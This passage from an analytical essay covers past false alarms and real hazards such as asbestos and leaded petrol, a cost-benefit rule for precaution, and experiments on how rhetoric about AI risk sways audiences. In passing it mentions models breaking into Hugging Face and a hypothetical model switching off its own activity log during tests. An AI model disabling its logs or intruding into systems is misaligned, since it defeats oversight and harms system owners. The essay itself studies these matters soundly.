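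- **Saccharin.** In 1977 the United States required warning labels on this sweetener because it caused bladder cancer in rats. Scientists later found that the mechanism does not appear to operate in people.
- **Swine flu.** In 1976 President Ford launched a campaign to vaccinate the whole country against an epidemic that never came.
- **Food irradiation.** US regulators withdrew permission to irradiate canned bacon in 1968 and were slow to approve other uses, although reviews since the early 1980s have found irradiated food safe to eat.

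The four false alarms make up less than 5 percent of the 88 cases, but that is not the share of all warnings that prove false. The sample contains only disputed cases, and critics of regulation had collected most of them to show that governments overreact, so false alarms should be overrepresented. Yet 28 of the critics' examples, including global warming and damage to the ozone layer, turned out to be real, which weakens their case.

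Other features of the study keep the number of false positives down. The scare over the MMR vaccine was false by any ordinary standard, and it led British parents to leave children unvaccinated. It is not among the four false positives because no government restricted the vaccine. Safety is also very hard to prove. Hansen and Tickner note that the international agency that classifies causes of cancer had listed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic. Many harmless products would therefore stay in the "jury is still out" group indefinitely.

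If every unregulated alarm and every undecided case were false, the number of false alarms would rise from 4 to 47, or 53 percent of the sample. The true number is probably somewhere in between, because some of the undecided risks will prove real.

The figure of 28 real risks is also open to challenge. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that Hansen and his colleagues called highly uncertain risks "real" on doubtful grounds, sometimes treating a regulator's deliberately cautious assumption as a measurement or an ambiguous statistical link as a proven cause. Hansen and Tickner accept that their classification involves judgement, and they published it so that others could redo it.

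The study also concludes that false positives are "few and far between" compared with *false negatives*, which are real hazards that governments failed to act on. It cannot show that, because it did not count false negatives. The Agency's two volumes describe many, but their editors selected them as cautionary tales. The lists also leave out forgotten warnings, some of which were false alarms and others accurate complaints from workers whom nobody believed.

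A second count, by Allan Mazur of Syracuse University, used a better sample. It covered 31 public controversies over technology and health between 1948 and 1971, from a list that an earlier researcher had made without knowing how they would turn out. According to *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his book in Resources, Mazur judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 not. That makes 58 percent valid, though with so few cases the underlying rate could easily be 40 or 75 percent. The figure also depends on judgement, since Mazur counted the 1959 scare over weedkiller on cranberries as false, while Hansen and his colleagues considered it unresolved.

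Mazur also looked for signs that could have helped people at the time judge which warnings to believe. Warnings were more often true when they came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than when they came from officials or campaigners, and when they appeared on their own rather than amid news of other scares. Warnings that sources or journalists had hyped were as likely to be valid as the rest. So when skeptics said that Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview "smells overhyped", they were relying on a sign that did not separate true warnings from false ones in Mazur's cases. These are only tendencies, and Carson would have done badly on the first two because she wrote as a citizen at a time of several other scares.

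### A century of asbestos

The first British warning about asbestos came in 1898, less than 20 years after large-scale mining began in Canada. Lucy Deane, a factory inspector, reported that the dust was injuring workers' lungs and that its particles looked like jagged glass under a microscope. Officials ignored her report but did not dispute it, according to Gee and Greenberg in *Asbestos*.

The next year a London doctor, Montague Murray, saw a patient who said he was the only survivor of ten men in his workroom. Murray told a government inquiry about the case in 1906, but added that factories now took considerable trouble to control the dust. The inquiry did not check what had happened to the other nine men, and left asbestos off its list of causes of industrial disease. By 1918 insurers in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers.

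Britain finally studied the workforce in 1930 and found lung disease in 66 percent of those who had worked with asbestos for 20 years or more. It introduced dust rules in 1931 but brought only two prosecutions under them in the next 37 years. In 1998, a century after Deane's report, the government decided to ban white asbestos, the last type in use. Gee and Greenberg cite an estimate of 250,000 to 400,000 asbestos deaths in the European Union over the following 35 years.

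Murray's reassurance recurred for decades. The cancers take 20 years or more to appear, so whenever researchers found deaths, manufacturers could reply that the victims had worked under earlier, worse conditions. In 1964 researchers told a New York conference that the danger at one regulated factory might have been "completely eliminated", though nobody could have known that yet. AI companies can make the same reply much sooner, because there is usually a newer model by the time outsiders have documented a model's faults.

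### Fifty years of leaded petrol

In 1922 a chemistry professor, Mansfield Clark, warned the US Public Health Service that adding lead to petrol would be a "serious menace to the public health". General Motors wanted the additive because it stopped engines from knocking. Its chief chemist, Thomas Midgley, replied that the company had considered the question very seriously, "although no actual experimental data has been taken", and was confident that streets would be almost free of lead.

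At least ten workers making the lead additive for petrol had died by 1925, when the Surgeon General called a conference on it. *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* (Needleman and Gee) describes a debate of less than seven hours. Industry speakers said that the additive was essential to America's progress, that all innovation carries risk, and that the dead men had been careless. One executive called it an "apparent gift of God". Emery Hayhurst, a health official whom the manufacturer was secretly paying, had privately agreed that lead was dangerous. But he feared that caution would stop the progress needed "if we are to survive among the nations", an early version of the argument about losing a race.

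A committee then studied 252 people for seven months and found no good grounds for a ban. It warned that longer exposure might give a different result and asked for the research to continue. The government never did that research. For the next 40 years General Motors and the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the additive, paid for all of it.

In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson showed that people's bodies contained hundreds of times more lead than their ancestors' had. Robert Kehoe, the lead industry's top expert, privately called him a "brash young man" and a "passionate supporter of a cause". The next year Kehoe appealed to inevitability, telling senators that nobody on Earth had ever been able to avoid absorbing lead. Patterson lost two research contracts.

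The Environmental Protection Agency ordered a phased reduction of lead in petrol in 1973, 51 years after Clark's letter. The industry said in an advertisement that removing lead would waste a million barrels of oil a day, while the agency estimated 30,000. Between 1976 and 1980 the amount of lead used in petrol halved, and the average American's blood lead fell by 37 percent.

Herbert Needleman did some of the research on lead and children himself, and the industry attacked him for it, so he is not a neutral historian. But others can check the letters and testimony that he and Gee quote. These sources do not prove that rhetoric caused the delay, because the companies also had money and political influence, and in 1925 there was little direct evidence about the health of ordinary motorists. The industry's arguments made that lack of evidence look like a reason to go ahead, when it should have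 prompted research.

### When a small chance is enough

A government that waits for proof will sometimes wait 50 years, and one that acts on every alarm will waste money. A simple rule shows where the balance lies. Let *p* be the chance that a warning is right, *L* the loss if it is right and nobody acts, *s* the share of that loss that a precaution would avoid, and *C* the cost of the precaution. Acting is worthwhile when

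*p* × *L* × *s* > *C*

which means when *p* is greater than *C* / (*L* × *s*). In the table, the unit is the cost of a cheap precaution.

| Loss | Share avoided | Cost | Chance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 | 1 | 4% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 40% |
| 50 | 0.1 | 1 | 20% |
| 50 | 0.5 | 10 | 40% |

Four percent is far below what a scientist would want before announcing a discovery, but the two standards serve different purposes. Shrader-Frechette, in *Mischaracterizing Uncertainty in Environmental-Health Sciences*, argues that in pure science, where nobody's welfare is at stake, it makes sense to guard mainly against false claims of harm. A regulator also has to consider the risk of missing a real harm.

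Swine flu fits the first row. Ford asked Congress for $135 million for the vaccination campaign. The 1957 flu pandemic had cost the country about $7 billion, some 50 times as much. If vaccination could have prevented half of a similar loss, the campaign was worth starting if the chance of a pandemic was at least about 4 percent. Officials had reason to think the chance was higher, because the new virus resembled the one that killed tens of millions of people in 1918–19, and flu experts thought a new strain always led to a major epidemic.

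So the campaign could have been a good bet even though it was a false alarm. The government suspended it after reports of 107 cases of a rare nerve disease, six of them fatal, and the evidence pointed to a higher rate among vaccinated people. Vaccination and the resulting lawsuits cost roughly $224 million, which would raise the chance of an epidemic needed to justify the campaign to about 6 percent. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. Officials thought distribution would then take too long, but storing it would have avoided nearly all of the injuries.

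Past false alarms should affect this calculation in two ways. The first is by changing *p*, the chance that the warning is right. Suppose the evidence suggests a 30 percent chance, and the record of similar warnings persuades a minister to halve it to 15. If the loss would be 10 times the cost of the precaution, and the precaution would avoid half the loss, it is worth taking only when *p* is above 20 percent, so the record changes the decision. If the loss would be 50 times the cost, the threshold falls to 4 percent, and the precaution is worth taking at either 30 or 15 percent.

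Even a very poor record may not justify ignoring warnings about large losses. Suppose 20 separate warnings each concern a loss of 50 units, and only one is right. Acting on all 20 costs 20 units and avoids 25 units of the one real loss. An observer might call the policy hysterical after 19 false alarms, although it saved 5 units more than it cost.

False alarms also do harm beyond the expense of the precautions. Mazur lists needless fear, regulators' loss of credibility and weaker handling of the next risk. If each false alarm does half a unit of such damage, the total cost of the 20 precautions is 29.5 units and the policy loses money. For a precaution to be worthwhile, the chance that the warning is right must then be about 6 percent, up from 4. People who warn about AI therefore have a reason to be careful with their forecasts, even if they think the danger justifies any number of false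 alarms.

We can learn nothing from the record of past alarms about *L*, the size of the loss, and little about whether a particular precaution would work. Other patterns in the AI debate do concern the quantities in the rule. A futility claim means that *s* is close to zero, a perversity claim that *s* is negative, and a jeopardy claim that *C* is larger than it looks. The rule can take account of each claim only if the speaker supplies a rough number. Costs are usually easier to state because, as the European Environment Agency pointed out in its first volume, the costs of prevention tend to be visible and immediate, while the costs of doing nothing are spread out and arrive later.

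### How far the record applies to AI

Warnings about AI risk fall into several kinds, each with a different history. The fear that chatbots will damage children's minds resembles earlier fears about radio and comics, so research on past moral panics is a fair reason to be cautious about sweeping versions of it. A warning that a model can break into computer networks is more like a warning about a chemical, because testers can measure the hazard. Britain's AI Security Institute measured it for Mythos Preview within weeks, whereas asbestos researchers had to wait decades for the cancers to appear.

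Warnings of human extinction have no useful track record, because no one would be alive to record a correct one. Near misses and smaller disasters with similar causes would be better evidence.

The rule can also mislead when the loss is enormous. If *L* is high enough, any precaution is worthwhile at any chance above zero, so a speaker could justify any demand by describing a terrible enough outcome. The estimated chance therefore needs its own support, such as test results or a detailed account of how the harm would happen. This applies to the 5 percent that the median AI researcher gave in the 2023 survey.

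The harm done by the precaution matters at least as much. A few weeks of testing before a release does little harm, so when the potential loss is large, testing is worthwhile unless nearly all past warnings were false alarms. A long worldwide halt would delay new medicines and much else. If it did 20 units of harm, a potential loss of 50 would justify it only at a chance of at least 80 percent, while a potential loss of 1,000 would justify it at 4 percent. "People always panic about technology" is thus a weak objection to testing and a somewhat better one to a halt, though judging either objection also requires knowing how large the loss could be.

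A fairer record for AI would avoid the gaps in the older ones by listing warnings as people make them, including obscure ones, with the date, source and predicted harm. Somebody would then have to check each warning after its deadline. The record would also need to include reassurances, because they are forecasts too. The government took half a century to act on the evidence against Midgley's assurance about clean streets.

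## Experiments on how these arguments affect audiences

A reply such as "they are only selling something" can persuade people to ignore a sound warning. Transcripts and votes can't show how often that happens, because too much else changes at the same time. In an experiment, researchers randomly assign people different messages, so a large difference between the groups afterwards probably comes from what they read. Some experiments have tested similar arguments on other subjects, and a few have tested messages about AI itself.

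### Feeling stuck with something

Telling people that a development is unstoppable may discourage them from fighting it and may also make them like it more. Earlier research on new restrictions had produced contradictory results. Sometimes people talked themselves into thinking a restriction was a good idea (*rationalization*), and sometimes they wanted the forbidden thing more than before (*reactance*). Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance versus rationalization*, proposed that the response depends on whether the restriction looks certain.

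The Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Situations They're Stuck With* describes one of two studies on how people respond to restrictions. Participants read that lower speed limits in cities would make people safer. Some also read that the government had decided to lower the limits, and were told either that the change would definitely take effect or that there was a small chance officials would vote it down. Compared with a control group, people who thought the change was certain supported it more, and people who thought it might fail supported it less. Across both studies, people also valued the restricted freedom less when the restriction was certain and more when it was not.

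If the same thing happens with AI, people who hear that nobody can stop it should view it more favorably, and people who hear that Congress might stop it should resist it more. This would also be a problem for regulators, because a proposed AI rule would be least popular while its opponents could still defeat it.

The comparison with AI is loose, however. The participants faced a small loss of freedom and had no reason to doubt what the experimenters told them. People who hear "AI is unstoppable" from someone selling it can suspect a sales pitch. They may also find it harder to rationalize a change that could take away their jobs or kill them.

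Laurin later looked at real changes. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* describes three field studies that she published in 2018:

- **Water bottles.** San Franciscans who answered a survey on the Tuesday after a ban on selling plastic water bottles liked the ban more than those who answered on the Tuesday before.
- **Smoking.** After Ontario banned smoking in parks and on restaurant patios, smokers gave lower estimates of how much they had smoked there than they had given earlier. Smokers who answered again just before the ban did not change their estimates.
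- **Trump's inauguration.** Americans viewed Donald Trump's presidency more favourably in the three days after his 2017 inauguration than they had beforehand. This was true even of people who had wanted another candidate or thought he performed badly on the day.

Laurin concluded that new measures meet less opposition once in force than polls suggest. This should encourage supporters of an AI law, as well as companies that prefer to release a product first and argue about it afterwards.

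These studies compared people before and after an event, so other news that week could have affected the answers. They also suggest that talk of inevitability has a limited effect, because knowing that something is coming seems to change attitudes less than living with it. Trump's inauguration was practically certain for weeks, yet attitudes still improved when it happened.

### Attacks on a scientist

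In *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018) compared the damage done by an attack on motives with the damage done by evidence that a study is flawed. They tested 439 American college students, then repeated the experiment with 199 adults from 39 states.

Each person rated 24 claims, half of which were included only to disguise the purpose of the experiment. Of the other 12, six appeared alone and six came with a sentence attacking the research or the researcher. In one example, a Dr. Martinez says that a chemical in a foot powder lowers the risk of some cancers. Depending on the version, participants then read that his study had no control group, that he had faked data, that the powder's maker had paid him as a consultant for over eight years, or that colleagues thought he was sloppy.

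Participants rated each claim from 1 (strongly favour) to 6 (strongly oppose). The table shows how far each attack moved the average rating towards opposition, compared with the same claim on its own. The figures in brackets are *Cohen's d*, the shift divided by the standard deviation. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

| Attack | Students | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| The study has a flaw | 0.63 (0.44) | 0.57 (0.39) |
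| He faked data in this study | 0.70 (0.51) | 0.67 (0.50) |
| He faked data in an earlier study | 0.79 (0.58) | 0.93 (0.65) |
| The company pays him | 0.59 (0.41) | 0.83 (0.58) |
| His university had low standards | 0.07 (0.05) | 0.07 (0.06) |
| Colleagues think he is sloppy | 0.15 (0.11) | 0.12 (0.08) |

Mentioning the payments did about as much damage as pointing out a real flaw. The differences among the top four rows could be due to chance. The two attacks on competence had no significant effect.

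Participants had only Martinez's word to go on, so learning about the payments should at most have returned them to the opinion they held before he spoke. For one claim, Barnes and colleagues report an average rating of 3.03 when it appeared alone, slightly more favourable than the midpoint of 3.5. A shift of 0.59 to 0.83 would take it to between 3.6 and 3.9, which is slightly unfavourable. If people with no evidence would have been neutral, participants overreacted, though this is a rough inference from a single claim.

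The result from Barnes and colleagues suggests that accusing an AI company of "regulatory capture" does more damage than calling it "amateur". Critics called Rachel Carson an amateur too, without much success. But Barnes and colleagues did not test pathologizing labels such as "doomer". Like "sloppy", "doomer" questions a person's judgement, but it also places the person in an unpopular group, which may do more harm.

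The study's design probably made the attacks more effective than they would be in a public dispute. Participants had no opinions to defend, because the researchers invented the claims or chose unfamiliar ones, and nobody answered the attacks. Amodei, by contrast, could reply to Sacks by pointing to the exemption for small companies. Expertise may also make people less susceptible to such attacks. Barnes and colleagues cite earlier research in which scientists considered a researcher's methods much more important than the source of funding. That research used a different measure, but it is a reason to have specialists judge a disputed safety claim.

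### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

The distraction claim is that warnings about human extinction draw attention and money away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions, misinformation and invasions of privacy. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that said "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" and called for serious discussion of actual risks.

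*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the steps of the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. According to this argument, such talk is a distraction because it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation, helps companies steer public debate towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about AI that does not exist yet.

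Swoboda and colleagues reply that no evidence supports the causal part of the first step. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, as warnings became more common, but the launch of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both. More investment could also pay for work on present harms. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about extreme risks from AI, but readers can check this reasoning without trusting him.

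Sunstein thought that a proper test of distraction would require running history twice. An experiment can do this on a small scale by showing warnings of extinction to some people and not to others. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three such experiments, run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in total. Participants in the first and third were American, and those in the second were split between Britain and the United States.

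Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits, depending on their group. A control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how much they would matter.

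Headlines about extinction raised the perceived ability of AI to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The table shows how the same headlines affected opinions about present harms, where a negative number would indicate a distraction effect.

| Rating of present harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | Not comparable | +0.12 |
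| They are likely (1 to 10) | Not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| They would matter (1 to 10) | Not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the rise of 0.18 was clearly significant after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they tested. The fall of 0.42 narrowly missed significance and did not recur in the larger third study. Averaging the two results for that question gives a fall of roughly 0.15 on a ten-point scale, which could easily be due to chance. In every group of the third study, people thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

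This is good evidence against the idea that warnings of extinction make the public care less about bias or job losses. It is much weaker evidence about the four effects that Swoboda and colleagues list, which involve investors, executives and legislators. Survey respondents can rate every risk as serious, but a Senate committee with limited hearing time has to choose among them. Researchers could test for these effects by asking participants or legislative staff to divide a fixed budget of money or hearing days among risks.

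Hoes described the result more cautiously for the University of Zurich than in her paper's title, saying that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" reduce attention to present problems.

### Political speeches about jobs

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on whether political messages about AI and automation move people to act. The researchers surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Some read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement by a fictitious politician, while a control group read no statement. The optimistic politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs. The pessimistic one predicted fewer and worse jobs and promised to protect workers. The balanced one combined the two.

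In the control group, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene and 45 percent were willing to sign one of three petitions on the subject. The table shows the change in percentage points.

| Statement | Wants intervention | Mentions job losses as a reason | Would sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No significant change |

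The paper's subtitle, that politicizing AI reduces mobilization, is too broad, because the pessimistic statement had no such effect. The balanced statement persuaded more people that politicians should act but made them less willing to sign anything. Most of the fall in willingness came from people who had no clear view beforehand. Hearing both sides may leave such people less sure what to ask for, though the experiment did not test this.

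About 43 percent of the whole sample said they would sign a petition, but only about 3 percent did. Of those who signed, 52 percent chose the balanced petition, 36 percent the pessimistic one and 12 percent the optimistic one.

The experiment is relevant to the investor Gavin Baker's complaint that Amodei's warnings have turned Americans against AI. A pessimistic speech about jobs made people want more regulation, but when Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 participants again about two months later, they found no difference between the groups. One speech therefore does not seem to have a lasting effect. Years of repeated warnings or losing a job might, but this design could not detect either effect.

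### Electricity, emissions and who delivers the message

In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave 2,142 Americans a positive text about AI's environmental effects, a negative one, or no text. The positive text described AI that saves energy in buildings, and the negative one compared AI's electricity use with that of whole countries. Half of the texts came from a scientist and half from a journalist.

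The texts had large effects on beliefs. On a scale from −100 (AI will harm the environment) to 100 (AI will help it), the control group averaged 8.5. The positive text raised that by 20.5 points and the negative one lowered it by 29.4. The texts affected policy opinions much less. On a similar scale, the negative text raised support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by 5.4 points. That effect was significant on a one-sided test, which looks for a change only in the predicted direction, but would narrowly miss significance on the more usual two-sided test. The positive text lowered support by 4.2 points, which was not significant.

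The texts affected other opinions unevenly. The positive text raised support for subsidising AI-controlled heating and cooling by 15.4 points and made people keener on AI thermostats, but the negative text did not make them less keen. The negative text worsened people's expectations of AI's effect on humanity by 10.5 points and lowered their intention to use AI in future by 9.3. The two texts are not quite comparable, because the positive one was about buildings and the negative one was about AI as a whole.

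That last figure is the closest these experiments come to supporting Jensen Huang's claim that warnings scare people away. But the warning was about electricity and emissions, and intending to use a chatbot less is very different from deciding not to study software engineering.

In Brodeur's experiment, it made almost no difference whether a scientist or a journalist delivered the message. This is compatible with the results from Barnes and colleagues, whose participants reacted to payments and fraud, because neither of Brodeur's messengers had an obvious reason to mislead. Together, the two experiments suggest that a speaker's job title affects audiences less than suspicion about the speaker's motives.

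### Extinction against jobs and children

Some safety advocates have concluded that extinction is a poor subject for a campaign. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. This method, called *maximum difference scaling*, prevents people from rating every message highly.

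Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children and then weapons of mass destruction. Inequality and mental health did worse, and existential risk came last overall. It was the worst or second-worst theme in most groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. The researchers suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to relate to something that has never happened, but they did not test these explanations.

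The ranking is useful to a campaigner who has to choose one leaflet. But the study had no control group, so messages about extinction could have ranked low and still had an effect. Suppose 30 percent of people would contact their representative without seeing any message, 40 percent after a message about extinction and 50 percent after one about jobs. The extinction message would rank below the jobs message even though it raised the share by a third. The wording of individual messages mattered too. One unpopular mental health message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality, pulled down the average for its theme.

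Trippenbach and colleagues openly want to mobilize the public, and they hope campaigns about jobs and children will create demand for laws that also reduce the larger risks. This is a version of the reformers' claim that good things go together. It may be wrong, because a law that keeps chatbots away from children need not require anyone to test whether a model can break into computer networks. Organisers who lead with one worry because it polls well, while mainly fearing another, are also open to the kind of attack on their motives that Barnes and colleagues found so effective.

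### Calming people with a definition

FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) recommends describing AI as a computer process that finds patterns in large amounts of data and adding that it is not aware or conscious the way people are. The advice is based on the institute's research from 2022 to 2024.

In a pilot with 250 people, 21 percent said that reading a definition had changed their understanding of AI. Three later survey experiments involved 7,867 American adults, some of whom read no message and served as a comparison group. In focus groups and interviews, people who had argued that AI could one day take over seemed reassured when they learned that it is not conscious, but the focus groups involved only 36 people and had no comparison group.

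The reassurance does not follow from the definition. OpenAI's models could break into Hugging Face whether or not they were aware of anything, and a system that pursues the wrong goal can do damage without feelings. The definition is as true of a spam filter as of Mythos Preview, so it cannot help anyone tell which is dangerous. FrameWorks Institute nevertheless counts the drop in fear as a success, because it wants people to concentrate on bias and discrimination instead of "unrealized dystopian concerns". It admits that the definition may encourage people to think of AI as objective and error-free.

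The definition also led people in the focus groups to start talking about AI as something that humans design and can decide how to use. Appeals to inevitability would tend to undo this shift. The shift is a good reason to explain how people build and control AI systems, and the explanation can include how control has failed.

### Opponents whom evidence would not move

Psychologists have put a version of the reversal question to opponents of AI. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper by Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello, Michael Inzlicht and others, reports four studies. An analysis of American news headlines from 2018 to 2024 found that those about AI used moral language at levels comparable to those about vaccines and genetically modified organisms.

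The researchers then surveyed representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI. Depending on the use, between 6 and 44 percent opposed it outright. An earlier abstract of the paper says most of these opponents would not change their minds even if AI proved beneficial. People who objected on moral grounds usually gave practical reasons. In the last study, the researchers invited earlier participants back after 75 or 573 days to do a task in which using AI would help them. Participants who scored one standard deviation higher on the moral scale used AI 42 percent less.

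People's moral views were not assigned, so this was not an experiment on rhetoric, and a third factor could explain both the views and the behaviour. It is still useful evidence about uptake. Someone who opposes AI medical advice on principle but argues in public that it is inaccurate will keep objecting after it becomes accurate, so answering the stated argument will achieve little.

A person may think that humans should make some decisions however well a machine performs, and better test scores do not refute that. Such a moral objection is not a distortion in itself, but it becomes misleading when the person presents it as a prediction about performance. Researchers would also need to ask enthusiasts whether they would still support AI if it turned out to be harmful. Without their answers, researchers can learn little from a high number of immovable opponents about which side is more open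 to evidence.

The finding also makes it easier to pathologize AI's critics. Introducing Oldemburgo de Mello's *AI's Fiercest Critics Are Opting Out of the Conversations That Matters Most* (2026), Inzlicht wrote that "otherwise smart people lose their minds" when someone says anything appreciative about AI. His evidence is about why many opponents hold their views, so it cannot show that a particular criticism is wrong.

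Research described by Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute suggests that most resistance to AI is more practical. It found that objections based on accuracy, cost or speed recede as the technology improves, and that only a small set of occupations remains off limits on principle. The two findings are compatible if only a minority of people object on principle and the size of that minority depends heavily on what the AI is used for.

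### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have tested how the claim that AI is unstoppable, or the label "doomer", affects people's views on AI policy. Laurin and colleagues tested the effect of certainty using speed limits, Barnes and colleagues tested the effect of personal attacks using invented science, and Battiston and colleagues tested the effect of speeches about jobs. An experiment on AI rhetoric would combine elements of all three studies.

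Participants would read a specific criticism, such as a report that a new model switched off its own activity log during tests. Half would see strong evidence, with the fault appearing in many runs and an outside laboratory confirming it, and the rest would see weak evidence. They would then see either no reply or one of three: a statement that nobody can stop AI anyway, a remark that the critic is a doomer, or an answer about the log. Finally, they would say what the criticism was, how likely they thought it was to be true, and whether they supported delaying the release for two weeks. These questions correspond to the three steps of uptake.

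The main result would be how much the strength of the evidence changes support for the delay. The figures below are invented and show the level of support.

| Effect of the reply | Strong evidence | Weak evidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reply | 60% | 30% | 30 points |
| Makes people more doubtful | 45% | 15% | 30 points |
| Replaces the evidence | 35% | 30% | 5 points |

If a reply lowers support equally in both groups, it has made people more cautious about the critic, but they still use the evidence. If it closes the gap between the groups, it has made people stop using the evidence, as a distortion does. An experiment that compared only average support would not distinguish these effects.

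With eight groups, the researchers would need about 2,700 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 15-point change in the gap, and about 24,000 to detect a 5-point change, which is closer to the effects that Battiston and colleagues found. They should also question participants again after two months. They should then repeat the experiment with "shill" or "denier" in place of "doomer" and a reassurance in place of the criticism, to see whether attacks on skeptics and boosters work the same way.

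### Warning people in advance

Psychologists have tried to protect people from misleading arguments by showing them a weak example first and explaining the trick. They call this *inoculation* or *prebunking* and have used it mainly against misinformation about subjects such as climate change and vaccines. None of the experiments on AI messages described above included such a warning, so there is no direct evidence that it would help people judge arguments about AI.

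The missing experiment could test it by briefly warning half of the participants before they read anything else. Because a motive attack or a claim of futility can be sound, the warning should not make people suspicious of every reply. Suppose unwarned participants rate both a sound reply and a distorted one at 6 out of 10 for persuasiveness. If warned participants rate only the distorted reply lower, at 3, they have learned to tell the two apart. If they rate both at 3, they have learned only to distrust replies, and would disbelieve even a manager who truthfully explains that the testing software restarted.

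If the warning mentioned only "doomer", participants would know which side the researchers favoured. A better warning would teach the questions about reversed facts, magnitude and evidence, with examples from boosters, skeptics and safety advocates.
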